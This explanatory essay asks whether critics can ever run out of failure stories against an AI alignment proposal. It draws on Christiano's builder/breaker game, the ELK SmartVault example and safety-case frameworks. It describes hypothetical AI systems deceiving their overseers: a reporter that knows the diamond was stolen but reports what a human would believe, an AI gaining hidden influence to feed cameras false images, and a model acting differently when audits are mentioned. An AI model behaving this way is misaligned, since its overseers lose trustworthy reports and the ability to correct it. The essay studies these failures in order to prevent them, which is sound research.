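# Whether the Failure Stories Against an AI Alignment Proposal Can Be Exhausted

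## Failure stories and what it would mean to run out of them

AI alignment research studies how to build AI systems that do what the people responsible for them want. Much of this work is experimental. Researchers train a model, observe its behavior and change the training. Some of the work is done on paper before any training begins. A researcher proposes a way to train an AI, and then the researcher or a colleague looks for a *failure story*, a step-by-step description of how a system trained that way could come to do serious harm. One plausible story is enough reason to revise the proposal, and researchers consider a proposal promising if a long search turns up none.

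The world is complicated and critics are inventive, so perhaps somebody can always think of another story about how an alignment proposal could fail. If so, a lack of known stories would show only that the critics had stopped looking. But people do sometimes build things that nobody manages to break, and sometimes they can explain why nobody will. Whether an alignment proposal could reach that point depends a good deal on what counts as a failure story and what it means to have run out of them.

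### A game between a builder and a breaker

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has described the method in most detail. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) described alternating between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. He wanted to rule out what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. A proposal can also fail by being uncompetitive. If the safe way of training an AI costs far more than the ordinary way, or produces a much weaker system, he expects somebody to use the ordinary way.

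Later that year the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano was working, published *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a long report that turned the alternation into a game between a *builder* and a *breaker*. The report applied the game to the problem of how to train an AI to report what it knows, when it is easier to train one that reports what a human would believe. This problem is usually called ELK, after the report's title. A round of the game has five steps.

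1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, a hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder describes the behaviour that they hope the training will produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad behaviour that the same training could produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible, either by asking for more and more detail until an inconsistency turns up, or by showing that the training would produce the good behaviour after all.

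If the builder wins the argument at step 5, the breaker has to find a new test case. If the breaker wins, the builder has to find a new strategy. One person can play both sides. The game can end well in two ways. The players may find a strategy that appears to work on paper and is ready for experiments, or they may find a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and makes them doubt that the problem has a solution.

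### One round in the vault

The worked example in the ELK report is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera, many other sensors, and many actuators that can stop even a sophisticated robber when operated in the right combination. No human knows the right combinations, so the owner trains an AI to find them. The central part of this AI is a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would show next. Humans rate the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted video rates highest.

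The ratings are unreliable because they depend on what the video shows. Some sequences of actions keep the diamond safe, while others lose it and leave a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. A human who cannot follow the actions will rate both highly. But the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations, because otherwise it could not have predicted what a tampered camera would show. The owner would like to find out about the tampering by asking the predictor.

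So the builder proposes to attach a *reporter* to the predictor, an extra output that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Nobody can supply reliable answers for the hard cases, so the builder trains the reporter on easy ones, such as runs where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is clumsy enough for a human to spot. The builder hopes that a reporter that learns to answer easy questions correctly will also answer hard ones honestly.

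The breaker now specifies how the predictor and the human reason in the test case. The predictor uses a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows running from each variable to those that depend on it. From the variables it has observed, it can calculate how probable the values of the others are. The human also uses a Bayes net, but a different one. The predictor's variables might record what occupies each point in space, while the human has a single variable for where the diamond is.

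In this world the builder hopes for a *direct translator*, a reporter that converts the predictor's conclusions into the human's terms. It goes through the points in space, finds the diamond and gives its location in words the human uses. The breaker answers with a *human simulator*, which ignores nearly everything the predictor has worked out. It uses only the actions and the video to calculate what a human would believe on seeing them, and gives that as its answer.

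| What happens in the vault | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy theft, visible to a human | No | No | Yes |
| A theft behind a perfectly faked picture | No | Yes | No |

Let *z* stand for everything the predictor has worked out, and *v* for the actions and the video. The direct translator computes an answer *T*(*z*), and the human simulator computes *H*(*v*). Humans produced the training labels by looking at *v*, so *H*(*v*) matches the labels by construction. *T*(*z*) also matches them wherever the humans are right. On a training set without human mistakes, the two reporters therefore have exactly the same error, so minimizing that error does not favor either one. If the humans do make mistakes, the human simulator copies them and scores better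 than the direct translator.

Christiano and colleagues did not claim to know which reporter would come out of gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a neural network's parameters in small steps to reduce its error. They thought the mere possibility of getting the human simulator was reason enough to look for an argument that this would not happen, or for another strategy.

The builder has one obvious objection left, which is that no real neural network reasons by inference in a tidy Bayes net. The report answers that the test case is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible, and that it would be strange for a strategy to work on messy, realistic predictors but fail on a simple one. It also expresses doubt that messiness would make honesty any easier to train. This answer seems right, but it depends on a judgement about what complicated systems have in common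 with simple ones, and a builder whose strategy relied on complexity could reasonably contest it.

The rules also restrain the breaker, who has to argue that the model understood the question, that its answer was unambiguously wrong, and that it knew the answer was wrong, for example because it correctly predicted every visible consequence of a theft while denying that a theft had occurred. Border cases and philosophical puzzles about what "knowing" means do not count. The human simulator meets all these requirements, so the breaker wins the round and the builder needs a strategy that this test case does not defeat. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked the same of entrants in the contest it announced in *Prizes for ELK proposals*.

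### Why one unlikely story is enough

The *worst-case standard* decided the round. Under this rule, a single plausible failure story defeats a proposal, however unlikely the story is. Engineers normally ask what a real system will probably do, so they might consider a proposal good even if it fails in some odd hypothetical world.

Christiano preferred the harsher rule for several reasons. Predicting what a real system will do requires knowing what neural networks learn, how their behaviour carries over to new situations and how it changes as they grow, and he wanted a method that would work whatever the answers were. The rule is also quicker to apply, because thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than working out how it behaves in practice. The players can use very simple imaginary cases, since the algorithm has to work in every case. The ELK report adds that a team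 can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement and test one.

A fear about timing lies behind these conveniences. A method that keeps human-level AI in check may stop working soon after AI passes that level, for instance because it relied on the AI being unable to outwit its overseers. If the method fails with little warning and progress is fast, nobody will have time to develop a replacement. A researcher who worries about this will take little comfort from good behaviour in present systems, and will want strategies that work however far developers scale up the models.

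The drawback is that the task may be impossible, as Christiano granted. He also did not think that theory could replace experiment. He expected applied work to need orders of magnitude more investment than theory, even if someone found a really good algorithm. He wanted both to proceed at once, partly because experiments turn up problems that theorists had not thought of.

### What makes a story plausible

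If one plausible story is enough to reject a proposal, it matters what counts as plausible. Christiano explained what he meant with an example similar to the SmartVault. An AI trained on human ratings finds plans for gaining influence that humans cannot see or understand, and it uses that influence to feed the cameras false images that people will like. He accepted this story because he saw no "contradictions between this sequence of events and anything I know about the real world", not because of how likely it was. He did think something like it was fairly likely in the long run, though far from certain. When Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked him in the comments how he could tell that a story was compelling enough to send him back to designing algorithms, Christiano answered that he treats a story as "plausible until proven implausible".

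That puts the burden of proof on the builder. Christiano himself said the bar for a failure story is low, and Shah suspected that a template story such as "it met a circumstance nobody had considered" would clear it against any proposal.

Still, some failure stories don't hold up, because an outline can hide a contradiction. Filling in the details tests whether the story is consistent. If the story says that an AI fools the humans, for example, the details should explain how. The AI might set some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole, then send a harmless-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Christiano and colleagues compare a vague counterexample to mathematicians' informal proofs, which are acceptable as long as someone could make them precise on demand. A failed attempt to do so is a warning sign.

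Christiano recounted one such attempt, which concerned imitative generalization, a proposal to search for models of the world that a human can understand and use to make predictions. In his failure story, an AI predicts everything, including human behaviour, by simulating atoms. Its model contains nothing that corresponds to the things people care about, and adding such concepts would make it more complicated without improving its predictions. He found that this story fails because a computer cannot run a detailed physical simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. This reassured him only temporarily, because the AI did not need to think in atoms. The same problem arises if it thinks in terms that are somewhat lower-level than human ones, or merely alien to them, and he could not find a flaw in that version of the story.

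The builder's side of the game worked as intended in this episode, but the builder gained little from it. Refuting one story did not refute the rest of its *class*, the set of stories that share the same cause. To rule out a whole class, the builder needs an argument that addresses the cause.

Under this definition, plausibility also depends on what people know. A discovery about how neural networks learn could show that a whole group of stories contradicts the facts, and those stories would stop counting even though the proposal had not changed. Christiano sometimes rules out stories on purpose when every algorithm looks doomed, by adding an explicit assumption about the world and discarding the stories that violate it. A builder who runs out of stories this way has shown only that none remain if the assumption is true. Since a story has endlessly many details, nobody ever checks all of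 them, and the players have to decide at some point that they have checked enough.

### Three ways of running out

In the same post Christiano guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy that looks like it works, meaning that he and others "can't come up with a plausible story" about how it leads to egregious misalignment. He said he based the guess on intuitions, including that problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often get solved or it becomes clear why no one can solve them, and that his own estimate would have been much lower ten years before. In the ELK report he put perhaps 50% on a worst-case solution to that problem being possible, and noted that his co-authors held different views. These are the estimates of a well-informed person in a young field, and there is no track record to check them against.

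The first estimate is about the failure stories people can come up with. One reader of the post recognized that Christiano had set this condition and was not asking for a strategy against which no plausible story exists. The same reader had already objected to the claim that inventing stories is a fast way to make progress. A safe algorithm has to survive every plausible story, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that it does without understanding how it behaves.

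Another commenter put the goal into logical form. Write *S*(*p*, *w*) for "proposal *p* is safe in world *w*". The method is then looking for a proof that

∃*p* ∀*w* *S*(*p*, *w*),

that is, there is a proposal which is safe in all plausible worlds. Computer scientists have techniques for statements of this shape, and they proceed much as the builder and breaker do. Pick a *p*. Look for a *w* in which it fails. Add that *w* to a list, find a new *p* that is safe in every world on the list, and go round again. The loop finishes when there is no failing *w* left to find. In a suitable domain a program can establish that there is none. People thinking about future AI systems can report only that they have not found one, and the loop has no instruction for that case.

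"We have run out of failure stories" could describe three different conditions. *Reviewers' exhaustion* means the reviewers can think of no other plausible failure story. *Absence of stories* means no plausible failure story exists, whether or not anyone has searched. An *argument for absence* is a reason to believe that none can exist, such as a proof under stated assumptions.

Suppose somebody devises a new way of training the vault's reporter, and twenty researchers attack it for two years and give up. This is reviewers' exhaustion, a fact about those twenty people and their effort. A newcomer who knows an obscure way that transistors misbehave may still break the strategy the next morning. Another strategy, forgotten in its inventor's notebook, might have no failure story at all, but nobody would have grounds for trusting it. If a researcher proved that the direct translator always scores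 better than the human simulator when the training data has certain properties, the proof would remove a whole class of stories at once, for as long as the data had those properties. It would leave the other classes untouched.

If a proposal has no plausible failure stories, competent reviewers will eventually fail to find one, but their failure to find one does not prove that none exists. It is some evidence, and its strength depends on who searched, how hard they searched, and whether they would have found a story had there been one. It also depends on the proposal. Christiano observed that failure stories become easier to tell as an algorithm becomes more concrete, so reviewers can fail to find a story merely because the proposal is vague. When he cannot think of a story, he specifies the algorithm further and tries again.

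He did not think the reader's distinction mattered yet. He replied that it would become important once there was an algorithm for which nobody could think of a failure story, which he thought was a long way off. The players would then try to explain why no story can exist. This is a sensible answer for someone whose proposals keep breaking, since a proposal with a known failure story fails all three conditions. It is less helpful to anyone who wants to know what the method could eventually deliver.

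Christiano wrote that he did not "expect to literally have a proof-of-safety". The best outcome he foresaw was some convincing arguments together with years of trying and failing to find a plausible failure story. Reviewers would then have run out of stories and have part of an argument that none exist. Another commenter had sketched a scale of standards for judging a scheme. The lowest is being able to say how the scheme works, and a higher one is being unable to think of a plausible way it could fail. The highest, which the commenter called the security mindset, is having a written argument, from concrete and very probable premises, that the scheme will not fail. Christiano saw that kind of argument as a further step in the same direction, and expected researchers to rely increasingly on experiments as they went further.

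Christiano would not have deployed an algorithm just because he had run out of failure stories for it. Wei Dai, who had drawn pessimistic lessons for alignment from the history of cryptography, asked what else he would do before letting such an algorithm become potentially superintelligent. Christiano answered that he would want a lot more work before using it anywhere a failure would be catastrophic: proofs of whichever key properties can be proved, an account of how the system could fail if the main claims were wrong, tests on inputs from people trying to make it misbehave, and training runs with the procedure made as bad as the safety arguments allow.

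## The argument that a critic can always tell another story

A search for failure stories can end only if the critic sometimes runs out of them. Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who created the Alignment Newsletter, suspected that a critic can always tell another. While summarizing Christiano's post for the newsletter, he noticed that he could raise against every proposal the worry that designers cannot fully control which patterns of thought a training algorithm produces, or how those patterns will behave in new circumstances.

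### A story with blanks in it

When Christiano asked for something more like a story, Shah wrote the worry out as a template.

1. The designers train a model *M* to do a task *X*, using an algorithm *A*.
2. While designing *A*, they fail to consider some circumstance *C*.
3. The model learns a heuristic *H*, which works in every circumstance they did consider and fails in *C*.
4. *C* happens in the real world, and the failure does harm.

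Shah defended the template by arguing that designers are finite, so even with powerful AI assistants they will overlook some circumstances that could plausibly arise. Any constraints they place on the model's thinking will be untested in those circumstances and may misfire. He compared this with human thinking, which works well in familiar domains and has to adapt when something like COVID-19 arrives, whereas a person teleported into a universe with different physics would not survive.

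The SmartVault story from the ELK report fits the template, which makes it easier to see what the blanks leave out.

| Blank | In the template | In the SmartVault |
|---|---|---|
| *M* | A model | The reporter |
| *X* | A task | Answering questions about the diamond |
| *A* | A training algorithm | Training on thefts that a human can spot |
| *C* | A circumstance nobody considered | A theft behind a perfectly faked picture |
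| *H* | A heuristic that fails in *C* | Giving the answer a human would believe |

A builder can work with the right-hand column, for instance by looking for training data with well-hidden thefts. The middle column gives the builder nothing to change, and no repair rules it out. Let *K* be the set of circumstances the designers have considered. The critic claims that *H* fails in some *C* outside *K*. If the critic names that *C*, the designers add it to *K* and revise the algorithm, but the critic can then repeat the template word for word about whatever is still outside *K*. Shah admitted that he usually could not fill in the blanks against designers with strong AI assistance, since they could presumably think of anything he could.

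He argued that the template seemed to pass Christiano's test of plausibility, because surely some way of filling in the blanks agrees with everything people know about the world. He did not claim that the template was probable. He could not tell how Christiano's own stories differed from it, except perhaps by being more concrete.

Shah acknowledged two exceptions to the template. First, he assumed an AI that can take a wide range of actions, so its designers can't make it safe by limiting what it can do. A chess program that can only print moves may play badly in positions nobody considered, but it won't hurt anyone. Second, the template would fail against a proof that a constraint never misfires, provided the proof assumed nothing about the circumstances the AI meets. He thought such a proof was more or less impossible to get.

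These exceptions expose a gap in the argument, because designers can cover a circumstance without having considered it, just as a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even covers numbers nobody has ever written down. If nobody considered *C*, the design may still protect against it, but only through a general argument, and *C* may violate one of that argument's assumptions. A chess program needs only a few assumptions that are easy to check, while an AI that runs companies or designs computers would need a great many. The template is therefore still mostly convincing against systems like that, which are the ones Christiano worries about.

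### What Christiano asked for in reply

Christiano did not deny that the template was plausible. He offered an even shorter one, in which the algorithm didn't work and then something bad happened. He described the whole search for stories as a way to find out, by adding detail, whether that trivial story is plausible. He starts with roughly Shah's template, then wants to know what about *H* and *C* causes the model to kill people.

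He usually starts by describing the model that training produced, which has to behave well on the training data and still plausibly do something lethal elsewhere. Then he looks for reasons the designers would end up with a different model, perhaps because it does even better in training or because gradient descent would find it more readily. If he finds one, he backtracks; otherwise he adds detail and checks the story again, until he is fairly convinced that somebody could fill in the rest. In the SmartVault case he finds no such reason, because the honest reporter has no advantage in training over the one that simulates a human.

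Christiano doesn't require a failure story to give a value for every detail. Sometimes an argument that a suitable value exists is enough, such as an argument that a big enough model could certainly compute some quantity. The ELK report, which he wrote with colleagues, gives an example of a story with a missing detail when it considers a reporter that reasons as well as it can using only human concepts. The breaker imagines that the vault's AI has found an attack that uses a fact about transistors to corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. The breaker could not know this fact, because in the story it depends on physics that humans don't understand.

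Christiano and colleagues still count this as a counterexample. A reporter limited to human concepts will miss any attack that depends on something those concepts leave out. The breaker has not specified the circumstance *C*, but has specified the heuristic *H* and explained why it fails in every *C* of a certain kind. Shah's template also leaves *C* blank, but doesn't include such an explanation. Neither man put it this way, but the comparison suggests that a critic may leave the circumstance open if they can explain why the heuristic would fail there.

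Christiano conceded that deciding when to stop asking for detail takes discretion. If he never pushed beyond the trivial story, he would have to accept it every time, but he would never finish if he kept pushing until somebody had specified the whole model, parameter by parameter. So he lets himself press a story for detail on any point, but only a bounded number of times before he has to admit that it seems plausible enough.

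Shah answered that he did not think he could reproduce this part, at least not yet. He added that the two of them didn't really disagree, and that he was describing what he could do, not judging the method. A later reviewer who greatly admired the post also listed the standard for a plausible failure story among its judgement calls.

Christiano had compared his position with that of a computer scientist who suspects that an algorithm is slow on certain graphs (networks of points and links). The computer scientist also begins with a vague hard case, such as two dense clusters joined by a couple of links, but can write out every point and link if anyone objects. Nobody can do that for a story about the world. Christiano thought this made the computer scientist's intuitions better grounded, but he saw it as mostly a difference of degree, since theorists rarely write out the graph either. That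 may understate the difference. Theorists seldom need the full graph because they seldom disagree, and when they do, they can settle the matter by writing it out, whereas Shah and Christiano had no comparable way to settle their disagreement.

### Whether templates should count

Suppose that templates count as failure stories. Then no proposal ever runs out of them, and the fact that a proposal still has one tells us nothing about it. A measure of evidence from safety engineering makes this exact. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend asking how much likelier some evidence *e* is if a claim *c* is true than if it is false. One formula they discuss, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

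(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | ¬*c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | ¬*c*)).

The measure is positive when the evidence supports the claim, near zero when the evidence is weak, and negative when the evidence counts against the claim. Let *c* be "this proposal is dangerous" and *e* be "a critic can tell the template story about it". A critic can tell that story about dangerous and safe proposals alike, so the probability of *e* is 1 whether or not *c* is true, and the measure is (1 − 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.

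Specific stories, unlike templates, can help distinguish dangerous proposals from safe ones. Suppose, for illustration, that good critics find a specific story for 90% of dangerous proposals and 30% of those that would turn out fine. Finding one then scores (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5 in favour of danger. Failing to find one scores (0.1 − 0.7)/(0.1 + 0.7) = −0.75, which is evidence of safety. The search can produce evidence of safety only if the players set templates aside.

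A score of zero does not make the template false, and the template may still be a good reason to be wary of every powerful AI system. Shah thought alignment proposals gradually reduced his worry by giving designers more control over what a model learns. On that view, the template always applies but becomes less likely to come true as the proposals improve. The worst-case standard does not measure this progress because it does not take into account how likely a story is.

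Now suppose that templates don't count. Somebody then has to decide how much detail turns a template into a story, and the decision affects whether the search ends. Let *S*ₙ be the set of stories still standing after the builder has asked *n* questions, and suppose that a story falls when the critic can't answer. Extra questions can only remove stories, so

*S*₀ ⊇ *S*₁ ⊇ *S*₂ ⊇ …

*S*₀ is never empty, because it contains the template. But with enough questions the set may become empty for any proposal, even a terrible one, because no critic can answer a billion of them. A builder could therefore reach reviewers' exhaustion just by asking enough questions. Christiano guards against this by limiting the number of questions and by treating a story as plausible until somebody shows otherwise, but he has no rule for setting the limit.

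A strict limit also excludes some warnings that deserve consideration. An engineer might notice that a model behaves oddly whenever its instructions mention an audit. If she can't say what heuristic the model has learned or why it might become dangerous, she barely has the start of a story by Christiano's standard. But it would be foolish to dismiss her, because she has an observation, which the template doesn't provide.

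One possible test of a failure story is whether it stops fitting when the builder changes the proposal. The transistor story passes, since it would no longer work against a reporter that translated the predictor's knowledge directly. The template fails because it reads the same for every proposal. But the test would also reject some real dangers for the same reason. For example, a thief could steal any model's weights, however its designers had trained it.

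### Three conditions for a counterexample

The ELK report tries to replace discretion with three conditions for a counterexample: the model understood the question, its answer was unambiguously wrong, and it knew the answer was wrong. Christiano and colleagues also suggest how the players might check the first two. A model probably understands the word "diamond" if it can predict how people would answer nearly any hypothetical question about diamonds. An answer is unambiguously wrong if it concerns something concrete and the situation is a central example of, say, tampering.

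The bare template does not meet these conditions. A breaker who says only that the reporter gave a wrong answer in some unforeseen circumstance has given no reason to think that the reporter understood the question or knew the truth. But a stubborn breaker can add the conditions to the template by saying that, in some circumstance nobody considered, the reporter understands the question, knows that the diamond is gone, and says that it is still there. All three conditions concern how the story ends, and the breaker can simply stipulate the ending.

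The other rules of the game prevent this move, because the breaker must also describe the bad reporter, and the builder may argue that training would not produce it. Christiano and colleagues say the breaker needs to fill in only the details that affect whether the strategy works, so nobody has to decide who is president in the hypothetical world. They are rarely fully precise before they feel they know who will win. This is sensible, but it relies on the same discretion that Shah said he could not reproduce.

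Some real dangers don't count as counterexamples under these conditions. Suppose a thief fools both the owner and the predictor, so the reporter honestly says the diamond is in the room when it is gone. The breaker has no counterexample, because the model didn't know that its answer was wrong. Ambiguous answers don't count either. Christiano and colleagues imagined a strategy that sometimes leaves reviewers unsure whether the model made a mistake but never lets them say that it definitely failed. They considered that a very promising result, though an owner who relied on a long run of doubtful answers might disagree.

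They set these limits deliberately, because their problem was how to get an AI to report what it knows, and they argued that solving this narrow version may be enough to deploy AI safely. This is a reasonable way to define a research problem, but a builder who had exhausted every counterexample of this kind would have dealt only with dishonest reporters and would still need a separate defence against ignorant ones. The conditions also do not guarantee that two judges will agree about a particular counterexample, though experiments can measure whether they do.

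### How safety engineers handle vague doubts

Safety engineers face the same difficulty when they write a *safety case*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For example, a reactor's developer claims that the reactor is safe, divides that claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. The broader term *assurance case* also covers arguments about security and other properties.

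Bloomfield and Rushby's framework, Assurance 2.0, is meant to make such cases more rigorous. Much of it concerns *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt some part of a case. A defeater may be evidence that a claim is false, or a reason to think the evidence for the claim is inadequate, for example because the engineers tested last year's version of the system.

Assurance 2.0 accepts vague doubts much more readily than Christiano does. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, let a reviewer attach a doubt as loose as "I think there's something missing here" to any part of a case. Until somebody investigates the doubt, their software treats the claim it points to as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, including the claim that the system is safe. Somebody must eventually either dismiss the doubt as unwarranted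 or sharpen it into a specific defeater and investigate that. If the defeater holds up, the developers must either change the case, and perhaps the system, or justify accepting the defeater as a *residual risk* whose likelihood and impact are tolerable.

Their worked example is an electric light. An electrician argues that a newly installed light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order. The argument also needs a side claim that there is nothing else to consider. A reviewer doubts the side claim, saying that these three cases are not enough. So far this is close to Shah's template. The reviewer then makes the doubt more specific by saying that each part may work now but fail soon. The electrician can answer for the bulb, which is a long-lasting LED, but nobody has investigated the switch or the wiring. The side claim and the claim that the light works therefore both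 lose their support, and the electrician has to extend the case to cover future failures.

Here a vague doubt led to the discovery of a real omission. If the electrician had demanded a full story first, the reviewer might have kept quiet. That is a good reason to let people register templates, as long as registering one doesn't settle the argument.

The side claim is also where the template does its damage. Some engineers argue for safety by listing every reason a system could be unsafe and refuting each one, a method that Bloomfield and colleagues trace back to Francis Bacon. It is close to what an alignment researcher does in trying to run out of failure stories. Let *U* mean that the system is unsafe and let *F*₁, …, *F*ₙ be the listed ways in which it could be. Refuting all of them does not establish that *U* is false unless the engineers also know that

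*U* → (*F*₁ ∨ *F*₂ ∨ … ∨ *F*ₙ),

in other words, that the list is complete. The template is simply a doubt about this line. Bloomfield and Rushby accordingly want evidence that a list of hazards is complete wherever an argument depends on one, and Bloomfield and colleagues concede that nobody can ever declare the analysis of hazards perfect.

### When reviewers may stop doubting

If the analysis is never perfect, the engineers need a rule for when to close the case. In *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2020) starts from the premise that full knowledge requires omniscience, so people can aim only for well-justified belief. He borrows a test from philosophy called *indefeasibility*, and his slides *Indefeasible Assurance* give two versions of it. The strict version requires the engineers to be so confident that no new information would make them revise their opinion.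 The more realistic version requires that they cannot imagine any such information.

The strict version demands confidence that no failure story exists, while the realistic version requires that reviewers have run out of stories. The template counts against the strict version, since there might always be information nobody has thought of. Its effect on the realistic version is less clear, because a reviewer can easily imagine that some damaging fact exists without being able to say what it is.

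The published wordings don't resolve this. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby require that the engineers have dealt with every doubt they identified and that no credible doubts remain. They also write that indefeasibility is lost "when there may be doubts that we do not know about". Read literally, this means no case is indefeasible, because there may always be such doubts. Bloomfield and colleagues later required that no *credible* new information would change the judgement. This is better, but it relies on "credible" as Christiano relies on "plausible", and a human reviewer has to decide what counts as credible.

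Assurance 2.0 can quantify the leftover doubt. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess confidence by probability as well as by logic. The simplest calculation defines doubt as one minus confidence and adds up the doubts. Suppose the electrician is 99% confident about each of the bulb, the switch and the wiring, and 95% confident that there is nothing else to consider. The total doubt is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.08, which leaves 92% confidence that the light works. Most of the doubt comes from the possibility that the electrician overlooked something. The worst-case standard does not accommodate a number like this. But the 95% is somebody's estimate, and Bloomfield and colleagues use such numbers to direct effort within a case, not to decide whether to accept it.

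This dependence on judgement troubles people who have tried to use the framework for AI. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies it to a case about the misuse of AI for cyber attacks, which includes the claim that monitoring will detect all novel attacks within a day. The template is easy to apply to this claim, since nobody can test a monitor on an attack that nobody has thought of. The paper attaches a defeater to the evidence for the claim and assumes, for illustration, that the remaining doubt is minor and concerns only the speed of detection. It then ignores that doubt, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for minor doubts. The paper objects that Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold for how strong the evidence must be, so practitioners have to propose their own.

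Standard lists of doubts might make reviewers more consistent, because a reviewer with a list is less likely to forget a familiar doubt. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts the doubts, or defeaters, found in publicly available safety cases, and offers the result as an initial guide that has not yet been tested on users. Such a list can't include a kind of failure that nobody has recorded, though, and the template is about failures of that kind.

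Safety engineers exclude fewer real dangers than the ELK conditions do, because a reviewer can raise almost any objection. But they can finish a case only by deciding that the remaining doubts are not credible or not serious.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

AI companies have begun to make decisions of this kind. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI described as an "aspirational north star". The company expected the rigour of aviation or nuclear power to be hard to match because new complexity emerges at each new level of AI capability. This is a mild form of Shah's worry, from the people who would have to write the cases.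 By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases as one of its new processes.

The September guidelines cover only training by reinforcement learning, not deployment, as The Indian Express pointed out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how the review is supposed to work. After one team has written the safety case, another team member looks for holes in the argument, independently assesses the risk, and writes a dissenting report. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, and any one of them can veto the run. If somebody later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company is to begin pausing all affected training runs.

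If a dissenter wrote only that the team has probably overlooked something, the team could reply that it has looked carefully, and neither would learn much. But a senior leader who found that reply too quick could stop the run on the same vague doubt, without filling in the template's *C* or *H*. A run is also meant to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert from the monitoring system within a set time. The monitoring is meant to catch known kinds of misbehaviour, though, so a vague worry about unknown kinds would not set off an alert. OpenAI has not found a rule for how much detail a doubt needs, but 卜 also reports that the senior leader in charge of a run is directly responsible for its safety case.

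## Infinitely many ways to fail and what their number shows

Shah's template doesn't include a particular failure, but a breaker seems always able to name one when asked. Designers train an AI on a finite number of examples. Infinitely many behaviours fit all of those examples but differ on other inputs, much as infinitely many curves pass through any ten points on a graph. Some of those behaviours are harmful. If the builder adds an example that rules out one of them, the breaker picks another that also fits the new example.

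Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* describes a recurring kind of counterexample, in which feedback meant to teach an AI some behaviour is also consistent with an AI that models the feedback process in detail and aims for good feedback. The human simulator in the SmartVault is one case. Demski warned readers not to mistake this for a prediction, since the breaker claims only that the feedback can't rule out such a system.

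The premise is true, since finite data alone never single out one behaviour. But it doesn't follow that the breaker will never run out of failure stories, as a small example shows.

### Counting the functions that fit

Suppose an alarm in the vault reads ten sensors, each of which is on or off, and either rings or stays silent. It computes a yes-or-no function of 10 bits, so it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. The designers have labelled 1,000 of them with the right answer. The other 24 could each go either way, so

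2²⁴ = 16,777,216

different functions fit the labels perfectly. If a thief can exploit a wrong answer on just one of the 24 inputs, half of these functions, 8,388,608 of them, give that wrong answer. And if the alarm accepted inputs of any length, infinitely many functions would fit.

Now suppose the designers know that only three of the sensors are wired to the alarm, and which three. Those sensors can produce eight patterns, each of which occurs in 128 of the 1,024 inputs. Since only 24 inputs are unlabelled, every pattern has at least 104 labelled inputs, so at most one function of these three sensors fits the labels. If two inputs with the same pattern have different labels, no such function fits, and the designers were wrong about the wiring or the labels.

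The designers don't even need to know which three sensors matter. Any two different functions that each depend on at most three bits disagree on at least 128 inputs. At most 24 of those are unlabelled, so the labels always eliminate at least one of the two functions. If the functions depend on the same bits, they disagree on some pattern of those bits, and at least 128 inputs contain that pattern. Otherwise, one function depends on a bit that the other ignores. The first function's remaining bits can be fixed at values where flipping this extra bit changes its answer. At least 256 inputs have those values, and they form pairs that differ only in the extra bit. The other function gives the same answer for both members of a pair, so the two functions disagree on one member of every pair, which is at least 128 inputs.

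| What the designers know about the alarm | Functions possible before labelling | Functions left after 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 16,777,216 |
| It depends on at most three sensors, unnamed | At most 30,720 | At most 1 |
| It depends only on three named sensors | 256 | At most 1 |

The labels are the same in every row, so it is a fact about the alarm that rules out the breaker's millions of functions. The breaker can still dispute that fact, for instance by suggesting that somebody connected a fourth sensor, but this is one story, and an electrician can check it by opening the box. Nobody can yet inspect a large neural network with the same confidence, so a builder who relies on this kind of restriction has to support it some other way.

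### One argument for an infinite class

A computer can list 16,777,216 functions, and a single proof can sometimes answer infinitely many failure stories. For example, a program that sorts lists accepts lists of any length, so a critic can tell infinitely many stories in which it fails, one for each list. A programmer can answer them all by proving that the program sorts the empty list and that, if it sorts every list of *n* items, it also sorts every list of *n* + 1. No general method finds such a proof for every correct program, but programmers do find them for particular ones.

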